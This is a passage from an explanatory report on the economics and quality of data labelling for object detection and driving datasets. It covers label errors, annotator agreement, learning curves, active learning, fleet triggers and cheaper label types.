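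| Dataset | Missing, all | Missing, large and clear | Badly placed, all | Badly placed, large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1 | 7.3 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
| KITTI | 57.4 | 2.4 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

KITTI goes from the worst of the four datasets to one of the two best for missing objects. Among large, clear objects, badly placed boxes are a bigger problem than missing boxes in every dataset except Cityscapes. In a sample of images, experts found that the new labels still missed 6 percent of visible objects in COCO and 12 percent in KITTI.

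The corrections changed test scores substantially. Object detectors are usually scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. On COCO, Grounding DINO dropped from 56.9 to 52.1, and most other detectors lost about four points. The ranking of the six detectors hardly changed, with only neighbours swapping places.

Penquitt and colleagues call the rankings "largely stable", which is fair for COCO but not for KITTI. On KITTI, RT-DETR, which had been trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written class name and had no such training, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and went from fourth place to first. The detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned to ignore certain objects that its original labels left out, which raised their scores on the old test and lowered them on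 the new one.

Software can help to find such errors, since a detector that reports a car where there is no label has found either a false alarm or a forgotten car. Most are false alarms. On COCO, people who looked at every one of these reports would find an error in about one in 50. When Penquitt and colleagues put the detector's most confident reports first and stopped at the best point, 38 percent were real errors, but the search found only half of all the errors there were. Three purpose-built methods did worse than this simple ranking. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a model on mistakes inserted on purpose and reports better results than earlier methods on real errors too, though it was not among the methods in that comparison. (General vision models are now taking on some of this checking.)

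### Agreement, and questions without one right answer

Developers rarely have a perfect answer key, so they often judge labels by whether two people give the same one. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose that 95 percent of the vehicles in a set are cars and the rest are vans. Two people who never looked at the pictures and said "car" at random 95 percent of the time would agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of cases. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the observed agreement goes beyond chance:

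kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two real labellers agree on 95 percent of the vehicles, and chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Perfect agreement would give 1, so 95 percent is much less impressive than it sounds. Even a high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right, because two people following the same bad instruction will agree on the wrong answer.

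The overlap between two boxes is usually measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted a pixel to the right, they score 0.98. With boxes 10 pixels square, the same shift gives 90/110, or 0.82. COCO scores detectors at ten levels of required overlap, from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector that placed the small box perfectly would still fail the three strictest levels if the labeller had been one pixel off.

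Some disagreements between labellers can't be resolved. A dark shape 80 metres away in the rain may be a pedestrian or a post, and a third opinion adds no evidence. Penquitt and colleagues kept the disagreement in the label. At least 11 people judged the class of each object, with another 11 if the case was ambiguous, and the label was the share of votes for each class. If 7 of 11 people choose "pedestrian", the label is 0.64 pedestrian, and a detector that assigns 99 percent to that class is overconfident. Experts who looked at a sample of the objects mostly agreed with the crowd. Classes they thought were clearly right had averaged between 74 and 84 percent of the votes, and classes they were unsure about had averaged about 40 percent.

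Even eleven votes are not fully independent if everyone sees the same suggestion first. The workers in this project saw a proposed class and could accept or change it. When others judged a sample of the same objects without a proposal, they chose that class less often, by 7 percentage points in Pascal VOC and nearly 17 among COCO's kitchen objects, where a bowl and a cup can look alike. There was no such effect for KITTI's street scenes. A reviewer who only confirms other people's labels will therefore miss some mistakes that someone labelling from scratch would have avoided.

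### One label or three

Take a choice between two classes, and workers who are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. If three of them vote, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Taking the majority of three votes cuts errors from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, at three times the cost. The third vote only matters when the first two differ, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of cases, so a team that requests it only then gets the same result and pays for an average of 2.18 votes per item.

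Majority voting helps less when workers make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each worker's errors come from the 5 percent of objects that fool everybody, and the other half are random slips. Voting removes most of the slips but none of the shared errors, so the majority is right 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 97.2 percent if all errors were independent.

Whether voting is worth the money depends on how else a team could spend it. A budget for 30,000 votes covers 30,000 images labelled once or 10,000 labelled three times. By a rough rule from learning theory, if a share e of two-class labels is wrong at random, N labels are about as useful as N × (1 − 2e)² correct ones. This falls to zero at e = 0.5, where the labels are no better than coin tosses.

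30,000 images labelled once: 30,000 × 0.8² = 19,200

10,000 images labelled three times: 10,000 × 0.944² ≈ 8,900

Labelling each image once is worth more than twice as much as taking a majority of three labels. With the cheaper voting scheme, the team could cover about 13,800 images, worth some 12,300 perfect labels, which is still less than single labelling would give. Under this rule, a majority of three never beats three single labels, however often workers make mistakes, as long as additional images cost nothing.

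If collecting one more useful image costs over four times as much as a label, it is better to spend the money on three votes per image. With the cheaper scheme, the threshold is about twice the cost of a label. An image of another street of parked cars costs far less than that, but a photograph of an overturned lorry may cost far more if a fleet had to drive for weeks to record one.

The rule also assumes that mistakes are random. If labellers leave out distant cyclists because the instructions are vague, adding 30,000 images labelled the same way will reinforce the omission, and the money should go on clearer instructions and relabelling.

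Voting on labels matters more for test sets than for training sets. If one test label in ten is wrong, a perfect two-class model scores 90 percent, and the gap between models that are right 97 and 95 percent of the time shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. A larger test set with the same rate of wrong labels would measure the smaller gap more precisely but wouldn't raise the perfect model's score.

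## When is labelling the limit, rather than raw data, computing power or model size?

Suppose a company has N useful recorded examples and a labelling budget of B, and each labelled example costs k. It can pay for B/k labelled examples but can't label more than it has recorded, so the number of examples in its training set is

n = min(N, B/k)

N excludes near-duplicates, such as the next frame from a car waiting at a red light. The company is short of labels if B/k is less than N, and short of recordings if N is smaller.

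A company might have 10 million useful street images and $1.5 million for labelling. At the crowdsourcing wage, a fine Cityscapes-style mask costs about $15 per image, so the company can label 100,000 images, or 1 percent of its stock. Labelling is the limit here, because doubling the budget would raise the training set to 200,000 images, while doubling the recordings would not enlarge it. But if the company only needs the names of the objects in each image, for which Han and colleagues paid 12 cents per image, the same budget covers 12.5 million images. That is more than the company has, so the limit becomes the number of recordings.

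A fleet of cars can record far more images than people can label. Shapiro, in *What Is Active Learning?*, a post for the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimated that labelling the frames from every camera on 100 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would take more than a million people. Shapiro gives no calculation, but the number is plausible. If each car had eight cameras, each recording 10 images a second, the fleet would produce 230 million images a day, and a million people working eight-hour shifts could spend about two minutes on each image. That is enough time to draw perhaps a dozen boxes, but drawing fine masks would take 43 million people.

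The estimate counts every frame, but N should count only the frames worth labelling. If that is one image in 200, 5,000 people would be enough. NVIDIA was promoting software that picks which frames to label, so it had a reason to present the most alarming case. Shapiro adds that training on all this data would take an infeasible amount of computing power and storage, so a company that labelled everything would soon reach another limit.

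### How error falls as the training set grows

Whether a shortage of labels matters depends on how much additional labels would improve the model. The usual description of a learning curve, the relation between the number of training examples and a model's error, is

error = floor + b × n^(−c)

The floor is the error that remains however many examples of the same kind the team adds. It comes from objects the sensors didn't pick up, pictures nobody can interpret and wrong labels in the test set. The rest of the error shrinks as n grows, at a rate determined by c. Its size also depends on b, which is larger for a harder task or a worse model.

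To halve the error above the floor, a team has to multiply n by 2^(1/c). With c = 0.35, that is 2^2.86, or about 7.2 times as many labels. Doubling the labels removes only about 22 percent of this error. The table starts from the 100,000 masks above and assumes that the model's error at that point is 8 percentage points above the floor.

| Error above the floor | Labelled images | Labellers' pay |
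|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 100,000 | $1.5 million |
| 4 points | 725,000 | $10.9 million |
| 2 points | 5.2 million | $79 million |
| 1 point | 38 million | $571 million |

The last row needs more images than the company has recorded, so by then recordings would be the limit whatever the budget.

A team may also stop because better accuracy isn't worth the price. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a startup that pays about $1 per image for recording and labelling together, and loses an expected profit of $1 million if its detector misses a target score. With c = 0.35, halving the error above the floor means buying 6.2 times as many images as the startup already has. If it already has more than about 160,000 images, the purchase would cost more than the $1 million profit, so it would do better to give up the target.

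### The evidence for learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured the value of 0.35 in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained image classifiers on parts of ImageNet, from one image per class to 800, and looked for the best model size at each step. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the models did little better than guessing. Beyond that, the loss followed the curve with c = 0.35, and they saw no sign of a floor. The value of c was 0.488 for top-5 error and 0.309 for top-1 error, the share of images where the model's best guess was wrong. Halving top-5 error therefore takes 4.1 times as many labels, and halving top-1 error takes 9.4 times as many, so a forecast of labelling costs depends heavily on how the team measures error.

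Better network designs lowered b but left c about the same. A design that cuts b by a fifth therefore reaches the same error with roughly half the labels, whether the team starts with a million or a hundred million.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used 300 million web images labelled by Google software, which got about a fifth of the labels wrong. They trained models on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of these images, then trained each model further on COCO's hand-made labels. Detection scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. This trend can't continue forever, because scores can't exceed 100, and over a thirtyfold range it is hard to distinguish from the curve above. Starting from the 300 million images instead of ImageNet's 1.2 million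 raised average precision on COCO only from 34.3 to 36.7. The number of COCO labels stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measured the value of noisy, software-made labels for pre-training, not of additional boxes.

Using a learning curve to plan a budget is harder than fitting one afterwards. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested such planning on seven combinations of task and dataset, including 3D detection and the segmentation of street scenes. On ImageNet, where their model needed 900,000 images to reach 67 percent accuracy, they fitted four types of curve to results from up to 600,000 images. The curves predicted the accuracy to within 1 to 6 points but misjudged the number of images by 120,000 to 310,000. A learning curve is nearly flat at that stage, so a small error in the predicted accuracy becomes a large error in the number of labels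 to buy.

Lucas and colleagues recommend buying labels in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each, and aiming slightly above the target because most of the curves underestimated how much data was needed. With this method, three of the four types of curve led to collecting 1.03 to 2.5 times as much data as necessary. In a single round, aiming higher could lead to far too much data, with more than 20 times the necessary amount on one nuScenes task.

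Newer models show the same diminishing returns. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a Meta model that outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat". The developers trained a simplified version on existing datasets and then added 1, 10 or 100 percent of their own human-checked labels. On a 100-point scale, the score rose from 23.7 without these labels to 34.0, 40.0 and 45.5, while people scored 70.8. Each tenfold increase added about 6 points. At that rate, matching people would take some 25,000 times as many labels, so labels alone won't bring the simplified model to human level.

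For 3D detection the largest experiment comes from Waymo. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, trained models on up to 51.2 million examples, each from a different ten-second stretch of driving. Software had labelled most of them. More examples reduced the loss at every model size, but the gains tapered off faster than in well-known results for language models. Li and colleagues suspect two causes, neither of which they tested. Mistakes by the labelling software would raise the floor, and the sameness of ordinary driving would make the number of useful examples much smaller than 51.2 million. (*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies similar curves for systems that learn from recorded driving.)

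### When more labels don't help

A learning curve for one model doesn't show what a larger model would do with the same labels. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) predicts error from both quantities, with a formula that also appears in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of such laws. If m is the number of parameters, and d and e play the same roles for model size as b and c do for data, the formula is

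error = floor + b × n^(−c) + d × m^(−e)

Suppose the data term is 8 points of error, the model term is 2 points and both exponents are 0.35. Doubling the labels removes 1.7 points, and doubling the model size removes 0.4. If the two terms were swapped, doubling the model size would remove more error. A team can be short of both labels and model size, because both contribute to the error. With labels and recordings, by contrast, the smaller number sets a hard limit.

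A small model eventually stops improving as training data is added. Hestness and colleagues saw this most clearly in speech recognition, where a model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. On ImageNet, they found that training on ten times as many images needed a model about 3.7 times as large. In a more extreme case, Li and colleagues trained their smallest model, with 25 million parameters, on the full Waymo collection and then on the public Waymo dataset. It scored 47.8 on a version of average precision that also penalises wrong headings, while a model with 96 million parameters trained only on the public dataset scored 66.8. Tens of millions of additional labelled examples couldn't make up for the small model's size. This matters for cars and robots, whose onboard computers restrict how large a model can be.

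Computing power was the limit in Google's 2017 experiment. Labels were plentiful because software had made them. The team had planned about ten passes through the 300 million images but stopped after four, which had taken two months on 50 graphics processors. Detection scores were still rising, from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after four. A team short of computing power may still benefit from more labels. Li and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, a smaller model trained on more examples beat a larger one trained on fewer.

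Labels can't help with something the sensors never recorded. If a van hides a child from every camera, there are no pixels of the child to label, and labelling more images of other children won't change that. Another sensor or an earlier frame might show the child. When Li and colleagues gave a lidar-only model four successive scans instead of two, with the same training labels, its score rose from 73.3 to 75.7. In a separate comparison, adding cameras to lidar raised the score from 74.9 to 75.7.

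Finally, there may be too few cases to record. *The feasibility of training nnU-Net to segment pediatric Wilms tumor* used a training set of 45 patients with this childhood kidney cancer. The Dice score is 1 when the predicted and true outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The median score was 0.38 with 5 patients, 0.84 with 10, 0.89 with 40 and 0.91 with all 45, so it was still rising when there were no more patients to add. A specialist could label another 45 scans in weeks, but a hospital may need years to see that many children with the disease. Overturned lorries are similarly scarce in driving data, although a large fleet may have recorded a few that nobody has found yet.

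Some medical imaging tasks also need only a handful of labels. In *Data-centric strategies enable cross-center generalization of convolutional neural networks*, researchers adapted an existing model to separate the brain from the rest of the head in CT scans. Five labelled scans raised its Dice score from 0.963 to 0.978, ten more added 0.0015, and going from 25 to 75 scans added almost nothing. By contrast, *Segment anything in medical images* reports that a model meant to outline many kinds of organ and tumour improved greatly when its training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 images, and again when it grew to about a million. Brains are much the same shape, so extra labels can stop helping on one narrow task long before they stop helping on a broad one.

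### How to find out which limit applies

A team can identify the limit by changing one input at a time and keeping everything else fixed.

A team can test whether it is short of labels without adding new ones. It trains the same model on random samples of, say, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of its labelled examples and scores each version on the same test set. If the error is still falling steeply as the sample nears 100 percent, more labels of the same kind will help. *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification* (2026) describes this procedure for ultrasound scans of the heart, using results from 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images to predict the error at 10,000.

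To test model size, the team trains larger and smaller versions on the full set. To test computing power, it trains for longer. To test the recordings, it can spread the same number of labels over twice as many drives or hospitals. If the score goes up, the old recordings were too alike. To test the sensors, it adds a radar or earlier frames without changing the labels.

Hestness and colleagues suggest checking for the floor by having people do the task with the same recordings. If people do better than the model, the recordings contain information that the model isn't using. The check is weaker when people are bad at the task, as they may be with a sparse lidar scan.

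A learning curve can look flat at its end even when much more data would still reduce the error. *Deep learning for deep learning performance* reports an experiment with 200 combinations of network depth and dataset share for outlining polyps, and 40 for brain tumours. In both, the gains levelled off beyond about 80 percent of the data. But going from 80 to 100 percent is only a 1.25-fold increase. If c is 0.35, that removes less than 8 percent of the error above the floor, while ten times as much data would remove more than half. The brain scans are better evidence of a real plateau, because tripling the labels from 25 to 75 should have removed about a third of the error above the floor but removed almost none.

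Changing one input at a time can also miss how the inputs interact. In the Google experiment, moving from ImageNet to the 300 million images raised the COCO score by 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. A team that had tested only the smaller network would have underestimated the benefit of the extra data. The label test is therefore worth repeating with at least one larger model. Poorly chosen training settings can also produce a plateau. Hestness and colleagues found that adjusting the settings usually closed much of the gap between their largest models and the expected curve.

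Another weakness of random samples is that they show only the value of more labels from the same places. A team that plans to expand from Phoenix to Boston needs to know the value of labels from Boston.

Sometimes neither more labelled data nor a larger model helps much. *Segment Anything* (2023), which describes an earlier model in the SAM series, reports that training on about a tenth of its 11 million images gave results comparable to the full set, and that enlarging the image-processing part of the model brought diminishing gains. Some of the remaining error may have come from the test datasets, whose labels followed drawing rules that the model had never learned.

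The limit can also differ between classes, which an average over all classes would mostly hide. On the public Waymo validation set, the model from Li and colleagues beat the best earlier model of its kind by 6.3 points for cyclists, 1.8 for vehicles and 1.1 for pedestrians. The gain for cyclists was probably largest because the public set has far fewer cyclists than cars, which left earlier detectors with too few labelled examples of them.

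Once the team knows how much error each change removes, it has to compare the costs. In the example with 8 points of data error and 2 points of model error, doubling the labels removes four times as much error as doubling the model. But if the labels cost $1.5 million and the larger model needs $50,000 of additional computing, enlarging the model removes about 0.9 points per $100,000, while adding labels removes about 0.1. The team should enlarge the model first, even though the shortage of labels causes more of the error.

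### What changes when software does most of the labelling

So far k has been the price of a label made by hand. If software labels every example and people work on only some of them, the cost becomes

k = machine cost + h × human cost

where h is the share of examples that need a person. The next table returns to the company with 10 million useful images and $1.5 million. It assumes that the software costs one cent per image, and that an image sent to a person still costs $15.

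| h | Cost per image | Images the budget covers | Training set | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15.01 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Labels |
| 10% | $1.51 | 993,000 | 993,000 | Labels |
| 1% | $0.16 | 9.4 million | 9.4 million | Labels |
| 0.5% | $0.085 | 17.6 million | 10 million | Recordings |

The limit switches from labels to recordings when h falls to about 0.9 percent. Additional recordings can enlarge the training set only when h is below that level, and they are then the only way to do so. The switch happens at a higher h for a company with a large budget or few recordings, and at a lower h for one with a huge fleet. With a billion useful images, the same budget would allow only 0.15 cents per image, less than the software alone costs, so the company would be short of labels even if nobody had to look at any of the images.

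The formula is likely to underestimate the human time needed, because the examples that software can't handle are usually the hard ones, so the time per example tends to rise as h falls. *SAM 3* gives times for labelling pictures of food and drink, where each item pairs an image with a phrase naming an object, and most of the images don't contain the object. An average item took a person 90 seconds from scratch, 50 seconds when software proposed the outlines and people checked and corrected them, and 23 seconds when software did the checking too. Most of this saving came from items without the object, which fell from 71 seconds to 6. Items with the object still took 152 seconds, compared with 236 by hand. They make up less than an eighth of the items but account for over three quarters of the remaining time.

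It also treats all labels as equally good. In the *SAM 3* experiment with the simplified model, a 45-fold increase in machine-made labels raised the score by only 2.7 points, from 30.1 to 32.8, whereas a tenfold increase in human-checked labels had raised it by about 6. Going from h = 100 percent to 1 percent in the table enlarges the training set 94-fold, which would remove about 80 percent of the error above the floor if every label were as good as a human one. The actual gain will be smaller if the software makes systematic mistakes.

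Human labels still improved Waymo's model when h was about 1 percent. People had labelled 600,000 driving segments, while the larger training set had 50 million examples labelled mostly by software. Training on the larger set first raised the 96-million-parameter model's score from 66.8 to 71.5, and further training on the human-labelled segments raised it to 75.7. Those segments therefore added nearly as much as a set more than 80 times as large. Human labels probably contributed more than this, because the labelling software had also learned from hand-labelled examples.

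## How far can a fixed labelling budget be stretched?

People's time remains scarce even when software does most of the labelling. A team can use that time better by choosing more useful images to label, or by labelling more images in less detail.

### Letting the model choose

In active learning, a model helps to decide which examples people label next. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a model on the examples labelled so far.
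2. Run it on the unlabelled examples and score each one for how much its label would probably improve the model.
3. Send the examples with the highest scores to the labellers.
4. Add the new labels to the training set and train again.

The score usually measures uncertainty. If a detector gives a dark shape a probability p of being a cyclist, its uncertainty in bits, called entropy, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. But a model can be uncertain because it hasn't learned what cyclists look like at night, or because the picture is too dark for anyone to tell, and a label helps only in the first case.

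Training several models helps tell these cases apart. If one model gives the shape a 90 percent chance of being a cyclist and another gives it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits measures how much the models disagree. If both models give 50 percent, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit but the disagreement is zero, so labelling the shape would probably add little.

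The score can also measure novelty. Selecting by uncertainty alone tends to pick near-duplicates, because a model that is uncertain about one frame of a video is usually uncertain about the next thirty too. A common remedy, core-set selection, represents each image as a list of numbers and repeatedly adds the image furthest from those already chosen.

### NVIDIA's experiment with night driving

Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, tested this kind of selection at NVIDIA. They had trained a detector on 850,000 labelled images, few of which showed pedestrians or cyclists at night, and had 2 million unlabelled night images from cars on the road. Eight models scored the unlabelled images, and the team took the 19,000 with the highest scores, alternating between the scores for people and for bicycles. Experts picked another 19,000 by hand.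 The team had both sets labelled, held back a tenth of each for testing, and trained one model on the rest of each set plus the original images.

On the two test sets combined, the models' selection raised average precision for bicycles by 5.9 points and the experts' selection raised it by 1.4. For people, the gains were 3.3 and 0.7 points. Labelling times for the two selections were within 5 percent of each other.

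The combined test favours the models' selection, because many of the test images came from it. On the experts' test images alone, the gains for bicycles were 3.2 and 2.3 points, and those for people were almost equal. This test favours the experts, so the real advantage probably lies in between. The experts also tended to pick long runs of images from a single video, which wastes labels. Haussmann and colleagues expected the experts to do better than a random selection, but didn't include one.

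They compared active learning with random choice in another experiment, on 847,000 images that already had labels. Starting from 100,000 random images, they added 200,000 in each round. The actively chosen set scored 70.9 against 67.7 for the random set after the first round, but only 69.5 against 69.2 after the third. The lead was bound to shrink, since by then each set contained 700,000 of the 847,000 images. When the software could also pick images already in the training set, so that hard ones appeared several times, the third-round score rose to 73.2 with only 402,000 different images. Repeating an image requires no new labels, and the random set didn't get the same treatment, so part of this gain comes from a better training method.

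Images that confuse a detector tend to be crowded. In a single-round comparison, the images chosen for disagreement contained 29 percent more boxes than randomly chosen ones, and those chosen by the highest-scoring method contained 92 percent more. Comparing methods on equal numbers of images therefore overstates how much labelling active learning saves.

### How often selection beats chance

Many experiments have found only small gains from active learning. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) tested it on three photo classification datasets. It improved average accuracy by 1 to 4 percent over choosing images to label at random. Training on altered copies of the images, or starting from a model already trained on other images, improved accuracy by up to 60 percent without any new labels. Some active learning methods added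 a little on top of both. Active learning also requires training a new model after each round of labelling, which meant 20 to 60 training runs per dataset. Werner and colleagues therefore recommend it only for gaining the last few points of accuracy.

A weak baseline can make active learning look better than it is. *nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025) compared selection methods on four sets of 3D medical scans, in more than 7,500 training runs. Every active method beat choosing blocks from the scans at random, but none reliably beat a slightly improved random method. Most of a scan is background, so a random block often contains no organ or tumour. The improved method picks a kind of organ or tumour at random and takes a block around one, as a person could do by leafing through the scan. Much of the apparent benefit of active learning had come from avoiding empty background.

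Two months later, the same group presented a better method in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026). It spread two thirds of the budget evenly over the classes the model predicted, and added random noise to the scores in early rounds so that the chosen blocks would differ more. The method generally beat the smarter random methods across 24 combinations of dataset, budget and block size. Its advantage also held on four further datasets with settings fixed in advance, which is good evidence that the group hadn't just tuned it to the first four.

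Driving video is a more promising case because so much of it is repetitive. *Best Practices in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (Mittal, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) chose 3,000 of about 40,000 frames from the A2D2 driving dataset and trained a model to give every pixel a class. The model's score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

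| How the 3,000 frames were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 56.1 |
| At regular intervals | 57.8 |
| Most uncertain | 60.2 |
| Core-set selection | 60.3 |
| All frames labelled, for comparison | 66.7 |

Core-set selection closed about 40 percent of the performance gap between training on 3,000 random frames and training on the full set. On Pascal VOC, a varied collection of photographs, the best method beat random choice by 1.6 points when each round added 10 percent of the images, and by under 0.2 points when each round added 5 percent. With rounds of 2 percent, random choice did better. In a varied collection nearly any image adds something new, and a model trained on very few labels is poor at identifying which images would improve it most.

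Results for 3D detection in driving are similar. *TSceneJAL* (2024) reports gains over random choice of 2.5 points on KITTI, 2.1 on a dataset from Lyft and about 1.2 on both nuScenes and SUScape. On KITTI, it matched random choice at about half the labelling cost. *HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) matched the accuracy of training on the full KITTI set with 24 percent of it. This saving is measured against labelling the full set rather than against random choice, so it can't be compared directly with the saving in *TSceneJAL*.

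Das, Xian and colleagues (2022), in *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation*, also cut the number of labelled images needed by about half. They trained a model on 1,000 roughly labelled Cityscapes images, used it to predict which classes appeared in the unlabelled images, and chose which of those to label so that rare classes were well represented. With 4,000 images chosen this way the score was 66.4, compared with 66.5 for 8,000 images chosen without the model. Halving the labels needed has the same effect as doubling the budget, which on the ImageNet learning curve removes about a fifth of the error above the floor.

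These differences are hard to measure reliably. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, notes that reported scores for random selection vary by as much as 13 percent between studies with the same dataset and settings, which is more than most of the gains above. A company can't easily check on its own data whether active learning saved labels either, because it would have to label a random selection as well, spending the budget twice.

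### Triggers in customers' cars

Active learning in these experiments picks from recordings that a team already has. A carmaker with a large fleet has to choose earlier, because its cars record far more than they can practically upload. One solution is a trigger, a rule that makes a car save and send a short clip when some condition is met.

Karpathy described Tesla's triggers at a computer vision conference in 2021. There were 221, all written by hand, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021). TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes one that looked for disagreement between the camera and the radar, and others that looked for cars entering or leaving a tunnel, or for vehicles with objects on top.

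Tesla combined the triggers with what it calls "shadow mode", in which a new network runs in customers' cars without controlling them. Software compares the new network's output with the older network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour. For example, if the new network reports a stopped car ahead and the driver carries on at full speed, the network has probably made a mistake and the clip is worth collecting.

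Tesla trained a first network on an initial dataset, ran it silently and used triggers to collect clips where it seemed to be wrong. The team corrected the labels, turned the failures into tests for later versions, added similar clips to the training set and trained the network again. They repeated this cycle seven times and spent four months developing the triggers. The final dataset had one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. Software labelled most of the objects, and people checked its work.

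A million ten-second clips add up to about 2,800 hours. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day, that is less than 0.3 percent of one day's driving. A far smaller fleet could have recorded that many hours, so the fleet's main contribution to this dataset was the search for unusual moments. Neither account of the talk compares the result with training on a million random clips, so the size of the benefit from searching is unknown, though there is good reason to expect a large one for rare events.

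### What a rare example costs

Suppose an overturned lorry appears in one frame out of 100,000, and it costs $1 for a person to look at a frame and label it. The cost of each lorry found is

price per label / share of labelled frames that show a lorry

With random labelling, finding one example of the rare event costs an average of $1 / 0.00001 = $100,000. If a trigger picks the frames and is right one time in ten, the cost falls to $1 / 0.1 = $10. The methods in the last few pages saved far less than this factor of 10,000 because those experiments measured average accuracy, which a very rare event barely affects.

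To be right one time in ten, the trigger can raise only nine false alarms for each lorry it finds, which is hard when only one frame in 100,000 contains a lorry. If it wrongly fires on 1 percent of ordinary frames, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each lorry, and the cost per lorry rises to about $1,000. That is still a hundredth of the cost of random labelling, so even a crude trigger is useful.

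The calculation leaves out the lorries that the trigger misses. A trigger that catches three lorries in ten still costs $10 per example, but the examples may all be alike, such as lorries lying across the road in daylight. Measuring the miss rate from random frames would cost $100,000 per lorry. A cheaper check is to add a second trigger based on a different signal, such as drivers swerving, and count how many of the lorries it catches were also caught by the first. This check does not detect lorries that both triggers miss.

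A trigger also misses whatever nobody thought to look for. Asked at the talk whether software could create the triggers, Karpathy replied that general ones wouldn't correctly represent the network's errors. He said a tunnel entrance was "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit". Sensor disagreement catches some unforeseen cases, but not when both sensors make the same mistake. Active learning has a similar weakness, since a model that confidently mistakes a white trailer for sky gives the image a low uncertainty score. It therefore makes sense to spend part of the budget on random frames, especially for the test set, because a test made only of triggered clips wouldn't measure performance in ordinary driving.

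### Points and boxes instead of masks

The other way to stretch the budget is to use labels that take less time to make. Cheng and colleagues tested a label that is more informative than a box but much quicker to make than a mask. A person draws a box, the computer picks ten random points inside it, and the person says whether each point is on the object or the background. Each point takes 0.9 seconds, and the whole label, including the box, takes 16 seconds, compared with 79 for a COCO mask. During training, the loss counts only the pixels at those points.

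On COCO, a standard model trained this way reached an average precision of 36.1, or 97 percent of the 37.2 it reached with full masks. On Cityscapes it reached 94 percent of its full-mask precision. Doubling the number of points raised precision on COCO by only 0.3 points, and giving 5 percent of the points the wrong label lowered it by only 0.2. The best box-only method at the time reached 31.8, about 85 percent of what the same kind of model achieved with masks.

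These percentages are for equal numbers of images, but a team with a fixed budget needs to compare results for equal hours of labelling. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much of COCO's training set a model would need with each type of label to reach 31.8. The table combines their estimates with the 43 seconds it took to find and name each COCO object.

| Label | Share of images needed | Seconds per labelled object | Average over all objects in the full set |
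|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 100% | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| Full mask | about 40% | 122.4 | 49.0 |
| Box and ten points | about 50% | 59.2 | 29.6 |

Boxes are 11 times as fast to draw as masks, but they saved nothing because the model needed two and a half times as many images. The ten points saved 40 percent. The best choice depends on how long it takes to find and name an object. On these figures, points are best when that takes between 2 and 237 seconds. Boxes are best below that range, and masks are best above it, because an object that takes so long to find is worth outlining in full.

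The result for boxes is now out of date. *MixSIS* (Wilms, Gülsoylu and colleagues, 2026) lists a box-trained system that scored 35.7 on COCO, compared with 35.5 for a standard model trained on masks. The two systems differ in more than their labels, but boxes clearly lose much less accuracy than they did in 2021. Since they take less than half as long per object as masks, they would now be the better use of a labelling budget on COCO. The better systems trained on single clicks still score lower, at 26 to 31.

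### Rough outlines and scribbles

In 2022, Das and colleagues compared coarse labels (rough outlines) with fine labels (careful masks) on Cityscapes, a driving dataset. They trained a model on 8,000 coarsely labelled images, which had taken 933 hours to label, and on computer-generated street scenes, which needed no hand labelling. They then used the model's confident predictions to fill in the unlabelled regions and trained it again. It scored 77.5, while a model trained on all 2,975 finely labelled images, which had taken 4,462 hours, scored 77.4. On BDD100K, another driving dataset, the scores were 58.5 with 466 hours of coarse labelling and 58.8 with 3,750 hours of fine labelling, though they simulated the coarse labels.

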